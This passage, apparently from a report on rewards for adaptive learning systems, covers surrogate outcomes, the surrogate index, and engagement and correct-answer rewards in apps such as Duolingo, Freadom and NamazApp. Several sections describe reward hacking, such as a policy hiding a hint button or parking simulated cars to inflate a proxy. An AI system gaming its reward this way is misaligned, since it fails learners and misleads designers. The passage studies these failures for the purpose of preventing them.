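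A designer can also make a mistake within the observed range by acting on something that occurs alongside learning without causing it. For example, half the students in a class might already know a prerequisite skill. Hints would make no difference to them but would help the others a good deal.

| | Share who open hints | Test score with hints | Test score without hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Know the earlier skill | 20% | 80 | 80 |
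| Do not know it | 80% | 60 | 40 |

Students who finish the lesson without hints average 72 on the test, and those who open hints average 64. A designer who sees only these averages might reward the system for lessons finished without hints. The system can most reliably earn that reward by hiding the hint button. Every lesson then counts as a success, and the class average falls from 68 to 60. More data of the same kind would not have helped, because it would only have confirmed the eight-point difference.

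Hiding the button is what Manheim and Garrabrant call metric manipulation, setting the measure directly without affecting the target. Their example is a teacher who alters grades. They also discuss changing a cause that the measure and the target share. If two tests agree partly because some students are better at taking tests, training everyone in test-taking will change both scores and weaken the agreement between them.

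In the fourth mechanism, other people respond to the measure. Suppose Ruth's school awards a badge for each skill the system counts as mastered, and she gets her older brother to type the answers. The system then counts adding fractions as mastered and stops giving her the practice she needs. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a cobra effect, after a story, possibly untrue, that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a reward for dead ones.

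People can also adapt without any reward from the designer. A publisher who knows that the system favours activities with large gains on a short quiz can write exercises that closely resemble the quiz. The forum post calls this category too broad to be very useful, and it does overlap with the others, since Ruth's brother and the hidden button both distort the measure. Designers still have reason to treat it separately, because a measure that passed every check before launch can fail once students learn how it works.

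### When an early measure can replace a late one

Medical researchers have studied for decades when to trust surrogate outcomes such as tumour size, because a trial that measures deaths takes years. Under the standard that the statistician Ross Prentice proposed in 1989, a test for no treatment effect on the surrogate should also be a valid test for no effect on the final outcome (*Informed decision‐making*).

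The main condition for this is that the surrogate captures everything the treatment does to the outcome. For an adaptive learning system, let *W* be the policy a student gets, *S* the short-term measures, *X* what was known about the student beforehand, and *Y* the score on a delayed test. The criterion is

*W* ⊥ *Y* | *S*, *X*

where ⊥ means "is independent of" and the bar means "given". Once we know a student's quiz score and background, finding out which policy taught that student should tell us nothing more about the delayed score. Lessons without hints fail this criterion: students who finish one average 72 when the button is available and 60 when it is hidden.

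The hint example is also a case of the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment improves a surrogate that is associated with a better outcome, yet makes the outcome worse. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* describes a drug for ventricular arrhythmias, a type of abnormal heart rhythm. Patients with these arrhythmias were more likely to die of heart problems, and regulators approved the drug because it reduced the arrhythmias. Later trials found that it significantly increased the risk of cardiac death.

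*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) lists three conditions that together rule out the paradox:

- Under either policy, students with a higher surrogate tend to have a better outcome.
- The new policy shifts the surrogate upwards, or at least not downwards, across its whole range.
- Among students with the same surrogate value, those under the new policy do at least as well on the outcome.

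Hiding the hint button violates the last condition. To check that condition directly, a designer needs delayed-test scores from students under the new policy, which the surrogate was supposed to make unnecessary. According to *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016), it is also not enough to show that the surrogate causes better outcomes on average. A policy might raise quiz scores for students whose later results hardly depend on the quiz and lower them for students whose later results depend on it heavily.

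### The surrogate index

No single quiz is likely to capture all of a policy's effects, so economists combine several early measures. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) uses two groups of people. In the experimental group (*P* = *E*), researchers know each person's treatment and early measures but not the final outcome. In the observational group (*P* = *O*), usually an earlier one, they know the early measures and the final outcome but not the treatment.

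The surrogate index is the outcome that the observational group's data predict from a person's early measures and background:

μ(*s*, *x*, *O*) = E[*Y* | *S* = *s*, *X* = *x*, *P* = *O*]

Suppose, among last year's students, each extra point on a fractions quiz predicted 0.3 more points on the delayed test, and each extra point on a word-problem quiz predicted 0.8 more. A new policy raises fractions scores by 4 points and word-problem scores by 1 point. Its estimated effect on the delayed test is 0.3 × 4 + 0.8 × 1, or 2 points.

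The estimate equals the true average effect under three assumptions. Here, *Y*(1) and *Y*(0) are the delayed scores a student would get with and without the new policy, and *S*(1) and *S*(0) are the corresponding early measures.

1. Unconfoundedness: *W* ⊥ (*Y*(0), *Y*(1), *S*(0), *S*(1)) | *X*, *P* = *E*. Among students with the same background, which policy a student gets has nothing to do with how well that student would do under either one. Random assignment guarantees this.
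2. Surrogacy: *W* ⊥ *Y* | *S*, *X*, *P* = *E*. This is Prentice's criterion within the experiment.
3. Comparability: *P* ⊥ *Y* | *S*, *X*. Students with the same early measures and background have the same distribution of delayed scores in both groups.

The groups must also overlap, meaning that the earlier data must include students like those in the experiment. Researchers cannot test surrogacy or comparability with this kind of data, because no student's treatment and outcome are both known.

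Athey and colleagues tested the method on nine years of data from a Californian job-training programme. In one county, the programme had raised employment by 6.4 percentage points on average over that period. An index built from the first quarter's data gave an estimate of 1.1 points, and one built from the first six quarters gave 6.1. Assuming that the average effect over those six quarters would last gave 11.7. The six-quarter index came close, but researchers needed the nine-year data to know that six quarters were enough and one was not.

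Athey and colleagues therefore propose a library of indices that researchers have checked against long-term results. They also recommend using several tests as surrogates to reduce the problem of teaching to the test. Test scores may still miss part of an effect. For instance, smaller classes may raise pupils' later earnings through skills that standardised tests do not measure.

A hidden common cause can make the index mispredict a policy's effect even if the policy affects the delayed test only through the quiz score. *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (Chen, 2026) gives a model that fits this case well. Suppose *U* is motivation and the policy *T* adds one point to the quiz score *S*, so that *S* = *T* + *U*, and the delayed test score is *Y* = *S* + *U*. Before the policy existed, *S* equaled *U*, so each quiz point predicted two points on the delayed test. The index therefore predicts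 that the policy will add two points to the delayed test score, when it will add only one.

Such errors are hard to notice. Chen tested the index on an email-marketing experiment with 64,000 customers, hiding most of the final outcomes. The estimated effect was off by 24.9%, and intervals that should have contained the true effect 95% of the time contained it only 7.2% of the time. A diagnostic check flagged a problem in only 11% of the trials.

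The method has also had trouble predicting effects on child development. *Learning plug-in surrogate endpoints for randomized experiments* (2026) compares several methods on data from a trial of early support for premature babies with low birth weight. The methods used measurements from the first two years to predict the programme's effect on IQ at age three. A linear surrogate index gave the estimate furthest from the effect the trial found.

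Technology companies report more encouraging results. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarises a workshop of experts from 15 online platforms and four universities, who largely agreed that short-term and long-term effects seldom point in opposite directions. In 200 experiments at Netflix, the results after two weeks would have led to the same decision as the results after two months 95% of the time. Changes to content quality were among the exceptions. When Facebook removed some quality controls, including one against clickbait, for a random group of users, the group was more active after a month but less active after two years.

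This evidence is only loosely relevant to education. The platforms wanted business results such as continued use, and their early measure was often the same quantity as the late one, measured earlier. A correct answer today and a score on a delayed test are much less alike. The workshop also discussed how a well-tested surrogate can fail once people try to raise it. Activity on day 7 might predict activity on day 60 in many past experiments, but a team that sends everyone a notification every seven days would break that link.

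### Reward hacking

Research on surrogates mostly evaluates changes that people have already designed. A learning system instead searches for the policy with the largest reward, so it may find changes unlike any in the past data. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) examines when such a search could result in reward hacking, where optimising an imperfect proxy leads to poor results on the true reward. For a teaching system, the true reward would be the target.

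Let *J*(π) be the expected total reward of a policy π. The proxy and the true reward are hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

*J*<sub>proxy</sub>(π′) > *J*<sub>proxy</sub>(π) and *J*<sub>true</sub>(π′) < *J*<sub>true</sub>(π)

A proxy is hackable if moving from some policy π to another policy π′ would raise the proxy and lower the true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, the proxy is unhackable.

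Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that cleans three rooms. The same arithmetic works for a course with three equally valuable skills and a test that covers only the first two. If each policy either always or never teaches a given skill, the worse of two policies never scores higher on the test, although the two may tie. Real teaching is less certain, so a worse policy can score higher. Suppose one policy always teaches the first skill and nothing else, while another teaches the second skill 90% of the time and always teaches the third. The first policy scores higher on the test, by 1 to 0.9, although students learn 1.9 skills on average under the second.

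If policies may choose actions with any probabilities, a useful proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does. For a finite list of policies, another unhackable proxy always exists, but a designer who cannot observe the true reward has no easy way to find it.

Almost every practical reward for teaching is therefore hackable, so the definition is little help in choosing between them. Measured gain in the twenty-activity example is almost certainly hackable because it ranks some pair of activities in the wrong order, yet choosing activities by measured gain helps students on average. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that a hackable reward need not lead to hacking. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that hackability does not determine whether the resulting policy is beneficial or harmful.

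Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, offer a definition closer to a designer's situation. It starts from a base policy, such as a teacher's usual order of activities, under which the proxy and the true reward are positively correlated. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy did:

*J*<sub>true</sub>(π) < *J*<sub>true</sub>(π<sub>base</sub>)

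By this standard, choosing among the twenty activities is not reward hacking on average, because the chosen activity does better than one picked at random. Hiding the hint button is reward hacking, because finishing without hints was associated with higher scores before the button was hidden, and the average score fell from 68 to 60 afterward.

Laidlaw and colleagues found the same pattern in five simulated settings. In one, software controlled some of the cars on a motorway and had to keep journeys short. Average speed was a sensible proxy under ordinary driving. The software maximised it by parking its cars on a slip road, which kept motorway traffic flowing freely but stopped the drivers behind them from ever joining it. The researchers reduced the damage by penalising policies that differed greatly from the base policy, and *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated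 Proxies* (2026) builds on that approach.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) treats it as a warning sign when the proxy rises from one training step to the next while an independent assessment of performance falls. This sign can miss a policy that exploited the proxy from the start, or one that raises the proxy and leaves performance unchanged. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows that a reward can do harm even when the system isn't exploiting it. If a poor activity earns slightly more than the system's current average, training can stall on that activity for a long time before finding anything better.

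All of these definitions compare how the true reward changes when the policy changes, which correlations in old data cannot show. The test for clicks, correct answers and estimated skill gain is therefore whether the change the policy makes moves the target as well as the measure.

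## Clicks, time and return visits as rewards

Educational apps already log what students open and how long they stay, so measuring engagement takes designers almost no extra work. Engagement covers at least five signals, though designers often speak of it as one quantity. A policy can raise any of these signals without teaching students anything.

| Signal | What the system counts | How a policy can raise it without teaching |
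|---|---|---|
| Click-through | Share of recommended activities that students open | Recommend striking titles or old favourites |
| Minutes spent | Time with an activity open | Choose slow videos or confusing exercises |
| Items completed | Exercises or lessons finished | Choose short, easy items that students have already mastered |
| Return visits | Sessions, or days with a session | Send reminders, or split one lesson over two days |
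| Ratings | Stars, or answers to "Did you like this?" | Choose entertaining activities that take little effort |

These signals can conflict. Duolingo's *Time spent learning well* recounts that the company at first judged changes to its language app by how many sessions learners completed. A learner with 15 minutes a day can complete five easy sessions or three harder ones, so counting sessions favoured changes that kept people on short, easy material, while counting minutes treats the two choices as equal.

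Time spent is also an ambiguous signal. In *ADVISOR*, Beck, Woolf and Beal (2000) trained the teaching policy of an arithmetic tutor to reduce the time students took per problem, and it did so with real students. A quick answer may come from a student who has become fluent, but also from an easy problem or a hint that gives most of the answer away. A slow answer may mean careful thought, confusion or a break. Designers have therefore sometimes rewarded more time and sometimes less, depending on what they assumed students were doing with it.

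Rewarding completed items can change which subject students work on. *Iterative Refinement of an AIS Rewards System*, by Wang, Ma and colleagues, describes what happened when Kupei AI, a Chinese after-school program for English and mathematics, gave points to the students themselves. Students earned one point whenever the program's estimate of their knowledge of a skill first passed 80%, and a leaderboard ranked them against their classmates. The median skill took about 6 minutes to master in English and 12 in mathematics, and English's share of completed skills rose from 47% to 60%.

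Students also began to skip the diagnostic tests, which earned no points. The tests had let them pass over skills they already knew, but they could earn points by practising those skills without learning anything new. The developers first raised the reward for a mathematics skill to three points, and English fell back to 51% of completed skills. They then gave points for skills demonstrated in a test, and the share of skills completed in tests rose from 35% to 54%. The versions followed one another over eight weeks without a control group, so other causes may have contributed, but after every change students moved towards the work that earned more points. A policy rewarded with the same points could make the same switch for every student at once.

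### Student ratings

Researchers most often judge educational recommenders by how relevant students find the recommendations, usually based on ratings. Askarbekuly, Fayzrakhmanov and colleagues (2025), in *An Outcome-Based Educational Recommender System*, object that this amounts to recommending more of what students already liked, without checking whether it helped them learn.

A classroom experiment shows that liking and learning can diverge. In a study published in 2019, Louis Deslauriers and colleagues compared two ways of teaching the same physics material to Harvard students. Some heard a polished lecture, while others worked through problems with guidance from the instructor. Those who worked through the problems scored higher on a test but felt that they had learned less. The researchers attributed this feeling partly to the extra effort, which students took as a sign that they were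 learning badly.

A system that chose between those two lessons by student ratings would pick the lecture. The experiment compared individual lessons in one subject, so it does not show that ratings always favour the worse option. Designers can still use ratings to find a broken video or an explanation that nobody understands.

### How collaborative filtering works

Recommenders commonly apply collaborative filtering to engagement logs, suggesting items that people with similar histories liked. The method needs no information about what an item teaches. *Personalized Recommendations in EdTech* (Agrawal, Athey and colleagues, 2022) describes its use in Freadom, an app that children in India aged 3 to 12 use to practise reading English.

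They began by giving each meeting of a child and a story a score:

- 1 if the child finished the story
- 0.5 if the child started it but did not finish
- 0.3 if the child opened its description but did not start it
- 0 if the child skipped it and chose another story

These scores form a large table with a row for each child and a column for each story. Most cells are empty because each child has seen only a fraction of the stories. Collaborative filtering predicts the missing scores from the known ones.

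Agrawal and colleagues used a version called matrix factorisation. It describes each child *i* by a short list of numbers *u*<sub>i</sub>, and each story *j* by a list *v*<sub>j</sub> of the same length. The predicted score is

σ(*b* + *c*<sub>i</sub> + *p*<sub>j</sub> + *u*<sub>i</sub> · *v*<sub>j</sub>)

where *b* is a constant, *c*<sub>i</sub> is how much the child tends to engage with any story, and *p*<sub>j</sub> is the story's general popularity. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results, which gives the match between the child's tastes and the story. The function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−*x*</sup>) turns the total into a number between 0 and 1.

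Suppose Ruth uses such an app, and *b* + *c*<sub>i</sub> is −0.5 for her. The model represents her tastes as (−0.5, 1.0), a story about a lost puppy as (0.6, −0.4) and one about volcanoes as (−0.2, 0.9). Her match with the puppy story is −0.5 × 0.6 + 1.0 × (−0.4), or −0.7.

| | Lost puppy | Volcanoes |
|---|---|---|
| General popularity | 0.5 | −0.3 |
| Match with Ruth's tastes | −0.7 | 1.0 |
| Predicted score without her tastes | 0.50 | 0.31 |
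| Predicted score with her tastes | 0.33 | 0.55 |

A ranking by popularity would put the puppy story first for everyone, while matrix factorisation puts the volcano story first for Ruth. The program searches for the numbers that best reproduce the recorded scores, and the entries in the lists have no preset meaning. One entry might separate funny stories from serious ones. If another separates easy stories from hard ones, a child who tends to finish only easy stories will get more of them. The formula does not include how well Ruth reads or what she would learn from either story.

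On past data, the average squared error of the predictions was 0.096. A simpler model that used only the story's popularity and the child's general activity had an error of 0.102, and predicting the same score every time gave 0.131. Most of the improvement over that constant guess came from popularity and activity, and individual taste added a little more. The method also needs a long history, so Agrawal and colleagues restricted it to users with at least 60 interactions, about 15% of the total.

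### More reading in a children's app

Agrawal and colleagues then ran a two-week experiment in the summer of 2021 with 7,750 of these experienced users. In one section of the app, some children saw the 15 stories with the highest predicted scores, and the others saw stories chosen by human editors. The other sections stayed the same. The results cover the 3,023 users who opened the app during the two weeks.

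| Average per user over two weeks | Editors' choice | Personalised | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement score, personalised section | 0.28 | 0.45 | 60% |
| Engagement score, whole app | 3.79 | 4.32 | 14% |
| Stories completed, whole app | 1.89 | 2.25 | 19% |
| Reading time in minutes, whole app | 12.65 | 15.15 | 20% |

The increase across the whole app matters more than the one in the personalised section, because children could have read the new recommendations in place of other stories. They seem to have read more overall, but the 14% increase has a standard error of 7 percentage points, so the true increase could be close to zero or nearly 30%. Children in the personalised group read for about two and a half minutes more on average over the two weeks. This is an estimate, because the researchers added up typical reading times for the stories each child finished.

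A policy could score well on engagement without getting children to read. Two stories that a child started and abandoned scored as much as one the child finished, and four opened descriptions scored more. This does not seem to have happened here, because completed stories in the personalised section rose by 78%, more than the score did.

The benefit went mostly to children with unusual tastes. Those who had done most of their earlier reading outside the most popular quarter of stories gained 0.33 points in the personalised section, while the rest gained 0.04, which is indistinguishable from zero. This suggests that matching stories to individual children helped. Some of the increase may also have come from choosing better stories for everyone, since the model's most widely recommended stories did better than the editors' most widely shown ones.

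The trial did not measure reading skill, and Agrawal and colleagues describe engagement as a proxy for the learning they could not observe. Most stories come with a quiz, but quiz scores were not among the outcomes. The researchers also could not tell what the children would otherwise have done with the extra minutes, such as watch cartoons or read a book.

### More sessions, lower quiz scores

Askarbekuly and colleagues measured both engagement and quiz results in a two-week experiment on NamazApp, a mobile app that teaches beginners how to perform the Muslim prayer. They randomly divided 5,751 learners among three methods. A fixed path gave everyone in its group the same sequence, chosen by the app's team. Collaborative filtering recommended what learners with similar histories had preferred. A knowledge-based method used a map of which activities help with which skills.

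| | Fixed path | Collaborative filtering | Knowledge-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learners | 1,963 | 1,856 | 1,932 |
| Sessions per learner | 5.63 | 6.16 | 5.02 |
| Click-through | 0.3026 | 0.3033 | 0.3007 |
| Mastery score | 0.4641 | 0.3899 | 0.4212 |
| Mastery score divided by sessions | 0.082 | 0.063 | 0.084 |

Collaborative filtering brought learners back most often but had the lowest mastery score, with 9% more sessions and a 16% lower score than the fixed path. The designers would have learned almost nothing from click-through rates, since the highest and lowest differ by about one click in 400 recommendations. The knowledge-based method scored about as much per session as the fixed path (last row), so its lower total score is in line with its smaller number of sessions.

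The mastery score is a weak measure of learning, however. It takes the learner's best result on any activity that tests a given skill, then adds up these results across skills. This rewards repeated attempts. If a learner's results are pure luck, spread evenly between 0 and 1, the expected score for a skill is 0.5 after one quiz and 0.75 after three.

A skill also counts as 0 until the learner takes a quiz on it. A method that recommends more quizzes, or spreads them over more skills, can therefore raise learners' scores even if they know no more than other learners. Askarbekuly and colleagues do not report how many quizzes each group took, so the fixed path may have scored highest partly because it tested more of what its learners knew.

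The experiment had no pre-test, so the scores do not measure how much anyone learned. This matters less for comparing the methods, because randomly assigning nearly 2,000 people to each group should make the groups' starting knowledge similar. There was also no delayed test, and the quizzes were the app's own.

The difference in mastery could also be due to chance. Askarbekuly and colleagues say a larger and longer experiment could establish statistically significant differences, and they don't report how much scores varied between learners. With groups of this size, the gap between the fixed path and collaborative filtering would be significant at the usual level only if the standard deviation of the scores were below about 1.2. The experiment illustrates how sessions and quiz results can rank methods differently, but it is weak evidence that collaborative filtering teaches less.

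### Levels completed in a fractions game

Some engagement rewards require students to do something closer to the subject. Mandel, Liu and colleagues (2014), in *Offline Policy Evaluation Across Representations with Applications to Educational Games*, worked on Refraction, a puzzle game in which players split laser beams into fractions to power spaceships. The game teaches seven concepts, each through two to four levels. Many children who found it online soon quit.

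The policy chose the next concept six times. It earned 1 point for each concept a player completed after the first. It earned nothing for the first concept because many players leave early for reasons unrelated to the order of the concepts, such as disliking puzzle games. It earned the point for the last concept only if the player also completed a final test level.

Mandel and colleagues learned their policies from 11,300 players who had received the concepts in random order. They then tested four ways of choosing the order, each on 500 new players. The adaptive policy earned 32% more reward than either random order or the game designers' order. The difference was 0.38 concepts, or about one level. The designers' order did slightly worse than random, but not significantly.

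This reward is harder to raise with trivial activities than a plain count of completed items, because the policy could not repeat a concept and could leave out only one of the seven. It still counts players who got through by trial and error, which Mandel and colleagues say is possible on most levels. The adaptive policy also seems to have given halves first to players who did well in the introduction, and a spatial concept with no mathematics first to those who did badly. That may have been a sensible way to keep struggling players from quitting, but some of the extra levels they completed may have taught them about laser puzzles rather than fractions.

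Mandel and colleagues defend the choice by arguing that players could leave at any moment, so a test at the end would have missed most of them, and that nobody can learn from a game without playing it. They also argue that completing a set of levels takes some mastery of the concept. They could have checked this last claim by giving a short fractions test to a random sample of players at different points in the game.

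### Reminders and weighted minutes at Duolingo

A policy that only decides how to invite students back has fewer ways to harm their lessons. Duolingo sends learners daily reminders to practise, and in 2020 its researchers Yancey and Settles published a bandit algorithm that chooses the wording. The algorithm's reward is a completed lesson, according to Duolingo's *Hi, it's Duo*. With the research, Duolingo released data on about 200 million reminders, recording whether the learner responded to each one within two hours.

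Choosing messages by a simple count of responses would have favored the wrong ones. Learners with a long streak (many days of practice in a row) often complete a lesson whichever message they receive, so reminders written for them would look effective even if they changed nothing. To avoid this, Yancey and Settles compared each message only with others sent to the same type of learner.

Duolingo's researchers also found that a message works better when a learner has not seen it recently, so they added a penalty for recent use that fades over time. Duolingo reports that the new system led more learners to complete lessons more often, including tens of thousands of new learners who returned. The algorithm had no control over the lessons, so it could not raise its reward by making them easier. Learners could still raise it themselves by completing the quickest lesson available to keep a streak.

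Duolingo has since changed how it measures learners' time in the app. After it replaced sessions with minutes, a small group of very active people dominated the total, and competitive features mostly led that group to do even more. The company therefore began to aim for a higher share of learners who spend at least 15 minutes a day. It then gave different activities different weights:

time spent learning well = minutes on the path + 0.5 × minutes on other lessons

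The path is the main course, including its built-in review. Other lessons include timed games and extra practice. Each minute on the path counts in full, while a minute of timed games counts as half a minute. Games therefore raise the number more slowly, but 30 minutes of them still add as much as 15 minutes on the path.

Duolingo used the measure in experiments on the app. Shorter lessons lowered it, although the company had hoped people would do more of them. Adding content to the course always raised it. Neither result shows how much people learned, since a longer course gives them more to do whether or not it teaches them better.

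The company supports the weights with research from Northern Arizona University and East Carolina University that found the number of completed lessons to be the strongest predictor of learning gains. In *The effects of frequency, duration, and intensity on L2 learning through Duolingo*, Sudina and Plonsky, of those universities, tested 287 learners of Spanish or French before and after six months of using the app as they wished. The language tests make this better evidence than app logs. But the learners decided how much to practise, so the more motivated ones may have completed more lessons and also studied harder elsewhere. The result therefore does not establish that a policy that gets people to complete more lessons will teach them more.

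Duolingo has sometimes treated engagement and learning as the same. In an account of its experiments, it described a leaderboard test as a success for both because people started and completed more lessons. Its researchers have also acknowledged a conflict between the two. In *How Duolingo's AI Learns What You Need to Learn*, Settles and colleagues write that easy material may keep students engaged but does not challenge them as much.

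### Precondition, cause or goal

The best argument for rewarding engagement is that nobody learns from software they have stopped using. Duolingo gives this as its reason for putting retention first, since learning a language takes regular practice over a long time.

A short experiment can miss the value of keeping students. Suppose one policy teaches each active student 1 unit a week and keeps 95% of its students each week, while another teaches 1.5 units but keeps only 90%. After two weeks, students who started under the first policy have learned 1.95 units on average, including those who left, and those under the second have learned 2.85. After 30 weeks, the first policy is ahead, with 15.7 units to 14.4. This example assumes that nobody forgets anything, but it shows why a two-week result like NamazApp's is not enough to determine which method is better over a year.

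Studies that test only people who stay have the opposite fault of leaving out those who quit. Duolingo's reported standardised test results, for example, come only from learners who had completed five units of a course.

In the 30-week example, engagement is a precondition for learning. The first policy wins because its students are still learning something each week. If it taught them only 0.5 units a week, it would end with 7.9 units and fall far behind, yet a system rewarded only for retention would still choose it. A designer who values engagement for this reason needs only enough of it for teaching to happen. Duolingo's target of 15 minutes a day fits this view, because a learner who already spends an hour in the app doesn't count any more toward the target by spending two.

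Engagement causes learning if getting students to use the software more makes them learn more. In *Streaks to Success?*, Aulagnon, Cristia and colleagues (2026) tested this with 60,000 pupils in grades 4 to 6 during a summer break in Peru. The pupils' families had an app that set 30 mathematics exercises a week. For six weeks, some pupils got messages about their streaks of completed assignments, while others got personalised reminders, a general reminder or no messages.

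Among pupils who received no messages, 5.3% ever used the app, compared with 8.1% of those who received streak messages and 9.1% of those who received personalised reminders. Among pupils who used it at least once, those with streak messages connected in 41% of the weeks, compared with 32% for those without messages. Personalised reminders were therefore better at getting pupils to start, while streak messages were better at keeping them using the app.

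In the following week, 1,503 pupils took a test in the app. Those who received streak messages scored between 0.13 and 0.17 standard deviations higher than those who received no messages, but not significantly differently from those who received other messages. Pupils with streak messages were also more likely to take the test, 3.0% against 2.3%, so the two groups of test-takers may have differed in other ways.

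Another comparison in the trial gives better evidence that the exercises themselves taught something. The app covered different topics in different weeks, and pupils did not know which was coming. Among pupils who connected for the same number of weeks, those who connected when the app covered probability did better on the probability questions. The same was true of the other topics taken together. A test from before the programme showed no such pattern. The final test came between one and six weeks after each topic's last exercises, so pupils retained at least some of what they learned for a week or more.

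Like Duolingo's reminders, the messages could not change the exercises, and pupils who came back got new problems from the national curriculum. A policy that also chooses the exercises can increase use by making them easier, and the Peruvian result does not show that the extra practice would then teach as much.

Engagement can also be a goal in itself. A company may want more use because it brings in revenue, and a parent may want a child to spend more time with stories and enjoy them, regardless of test scores. For that parent, Freadom's extra two and a half minutes are a small success that the app measured directly. A parent who installed Freadom to improve the child's English would need a reading test to know whether the extra minutes helped.

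## Correct answers as a reward

A right answer is usually better evidence of learning than a click, and it is easy to collect because the software already marks every exercise. But designers can define a right answer in several ways, and a policy can raise the reward under each definition without teaching. Suppose Ruth types 2/5 for 1/2 + 1/3 and the system shows her a hint about common denominators.

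| Right answer that counts | What it means for Ruth | How a policy can raise it without teaching |
|---|---|---|
| On the second attempt | She solves 1/2 + 1/3 after the hint | Choose hints that give most of the answer away |
| On the next item | She solves the next exercise at the first try | Choose an easy exercise |
| Over the rest of the session | She solves most of the remaining exercises at the first try | Keep to one kind of exercise that she can already do |
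| Without help | She solves similar sums with the hints turned off | Drill the sums that the test contains |

Answers without help are closest to the target, especially if they come from a delayed test.

### Why the next right answer favours easy items

A simple formula, invented for illustration, shows the problem with rewarding the next right answer. Suppose a student who has probability *p* of getting an item right learns 0.8*p*(1 − *p*) units from it. This assumes that students learn nothing from items they are certain to get right or wrong, and most from items in between.

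| Chance of a right answer | Learning per item | Right answers in 20 items | Learning in 20 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.200 | 10 | 4.0 |
| 0.70 | 0.168 | 14 | 3.4 |
| 0.85 | 0.102 | 17 | 2.0 |
| 0.95 | 0.038 | 19 | 0.8 |

A system rewarded for the next correct answer selects the item with a 0.95 chance of success, although the student would learn more than five times as much from the item with a 0.50 chance.

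Planning further ahead does not necessarily help. A system that can always find another easy item already earns 0.95 per item, so teaching the student something new could add at most 0.05 to each later reward. The incentive changes when the course sets the exercises in advance. If Ruth has to do twenty fraction additions with different denominators, the system can only get more right answers by helping her with them. Rewarding right answers is therefore less risky when the policy chooses the help than when it chooses the questions, as long as the help does not supply the answer.

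A small simulation shows how rewarding correct answers can shape the mix of activities. *PedagoReLearn* (Hallmark, 2026) trained a policy to choose between teaching, quizzing and reviewing for simulated students. The policy earned 1 point for a correct quiz answer and lost 0.2 for a wrong one. It also lost 1 point for every step and earned 500 once the student had mastered every concept. Students reached mastery in about 25 or 26 steps under the trained policy, compared with 37 under a fixed rotation of the three activities.

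Quizzes made up 36.1% of the trained policy's choices in one version and 38.6% in another, compared with 33.3% in the fixed rotation. Hallmark calls this policy quiz-dominant and attributes the shift to the point for right answers. But the shift is small, and the bonus for finishing probably mattered more. The policy discounted later rewards by 10% per step, so at the start of a 25-step course, finishing one step sooner was worth about 4 points.

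The simulated students also never forgot anything, so reviews had no lasting benefit for them. Because quizzes can help real students remember, the simulation cannot show whether a few more quizzes would do any harm.

### Aiming for a target success rate

Designers often keep a system from choosing easy items by giving it a target success rate, such as 70%. The system picks the item whose predicted chance of success is closest to the target. The CK-12 tutor does something similar by choosing questions that match its estimate of the student's ability. In the six science courses that Schmucker and colleagues studied, students got between 63% and 69% of questions right on the first attempt.

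The best evidence for matching difficulty to the student comes from a five-month Python course at ten high schools in Taipei, described in *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers randomly gave students either a fixed sequence from easy to hard or an adaptive one. Both groups had the same lessons and AI tutor, and had to solve a minimum number of harder problems in each module. The 770 students in the analysis then took a written exam without digital devices.

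Students given the adaptive sequence scored 0.15 standard deviations higher, although the two groups completed almost the same number of problems. The gain was 0.22 standard deviations for beginners and close to zero for students who already knew some Python. The adaptive group worked on harder problems on average, spent more time on the platform and made more attempts. Chung and colleagues think this extra effort explains most of the gain, but they do not treat that as proven because they did not assign effort at random.

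Their system had no target success rate. It estimated how well and how fast each student was learning, simulated many possible sequences of problems, and assigned the first problem from the sequence that led to the highest estimated mastery. It could not rely on first-attempt success, because students rarely got a program right on the first try and often failed only because of a typing error, so it used a language model to estimate how many serious attempts each student had needed. The trial therefore supports adapting difficulty to the student, but not aiming for any particular success rate.

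The right target success rate depends on how students learn. With the formula 0.8*p*(1 − *p*), the best rate is 50%. If learning were proportional to *p*²(1 − *p*), because students learn more when they succeed, the best rate would be 67%. The best rate may also differ between students. In a pilot of the Taipei course, harder problems were associated with higher exam scores only for students who had programmed before, although that analysis had only 28 observations.

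A system can meet a target for average success with badly chosen exercises. To keep Ruth at 70%, it could give her seven exercises she is certain to get right for every three that are far beyond her. By the formula, she would learn nothing from any of them, while ten exercises with a 70% chance of success would each teach her 0.168 units. Setting the target for each item prevents this, but the system then depends on accurate predictions. Guessing also gives Ruth a 50% chance of success on a true-false question she does not understand at all, the same chance she might have on a well-chosen exercise.

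Once a system holds the success rate near a target, that rate also stops being useful for judging progress. Ruth might get 70% right in both September and June, even though she had moved from halves and quarters to algebra. The designers would have to look at the difficulty of the exercises to see that she had improved.

### Choosing help for a million students

In the CK-12 study, a student in a practice session answered questions until they got ten right or the questions ran out. The policy being trained had no control over the questions. After a wrong first answer, the system showed one piece of help and the student tried again. The help could be a hint, a lesson paragraph, a definition, the first letter of the answer or the removal of a wrong option. Sometimes the system just asked the student to try again.

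Schmucker and colleagues collected data from about one million students who had received help at random. They kept the questions for which at least 100 students had received each piece of help, which left 43,355 pieces of help for 10,210 questions. They also dropped sessions with fewer than five answered questions, so their estimates could miss harm from help that made students give up almost immediately.

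They then compared seven measures of success. The correlations below come from 1,336 biology questions and compare students who got the same question wrong.

| Measure | What it records | Correlation with estimated ability |
|---|---|---|
| Second attempt | Whether the student was right after the help | 0.27 |
| Estimated ability | First attempts over the whole session, adjusted for difficulty | |
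| Session success | Whether the student reached ten right answers | 0.35 |
| Later success rate | Share of later questions right at the first attempt | 0.64 |
| Next question | Whether the student got the next question right | 0.36 |
| Later response time | Average seconds per later question | 0.23 |
| Confidence | The student's own rating at the end, from 1 to 3 | Very low |

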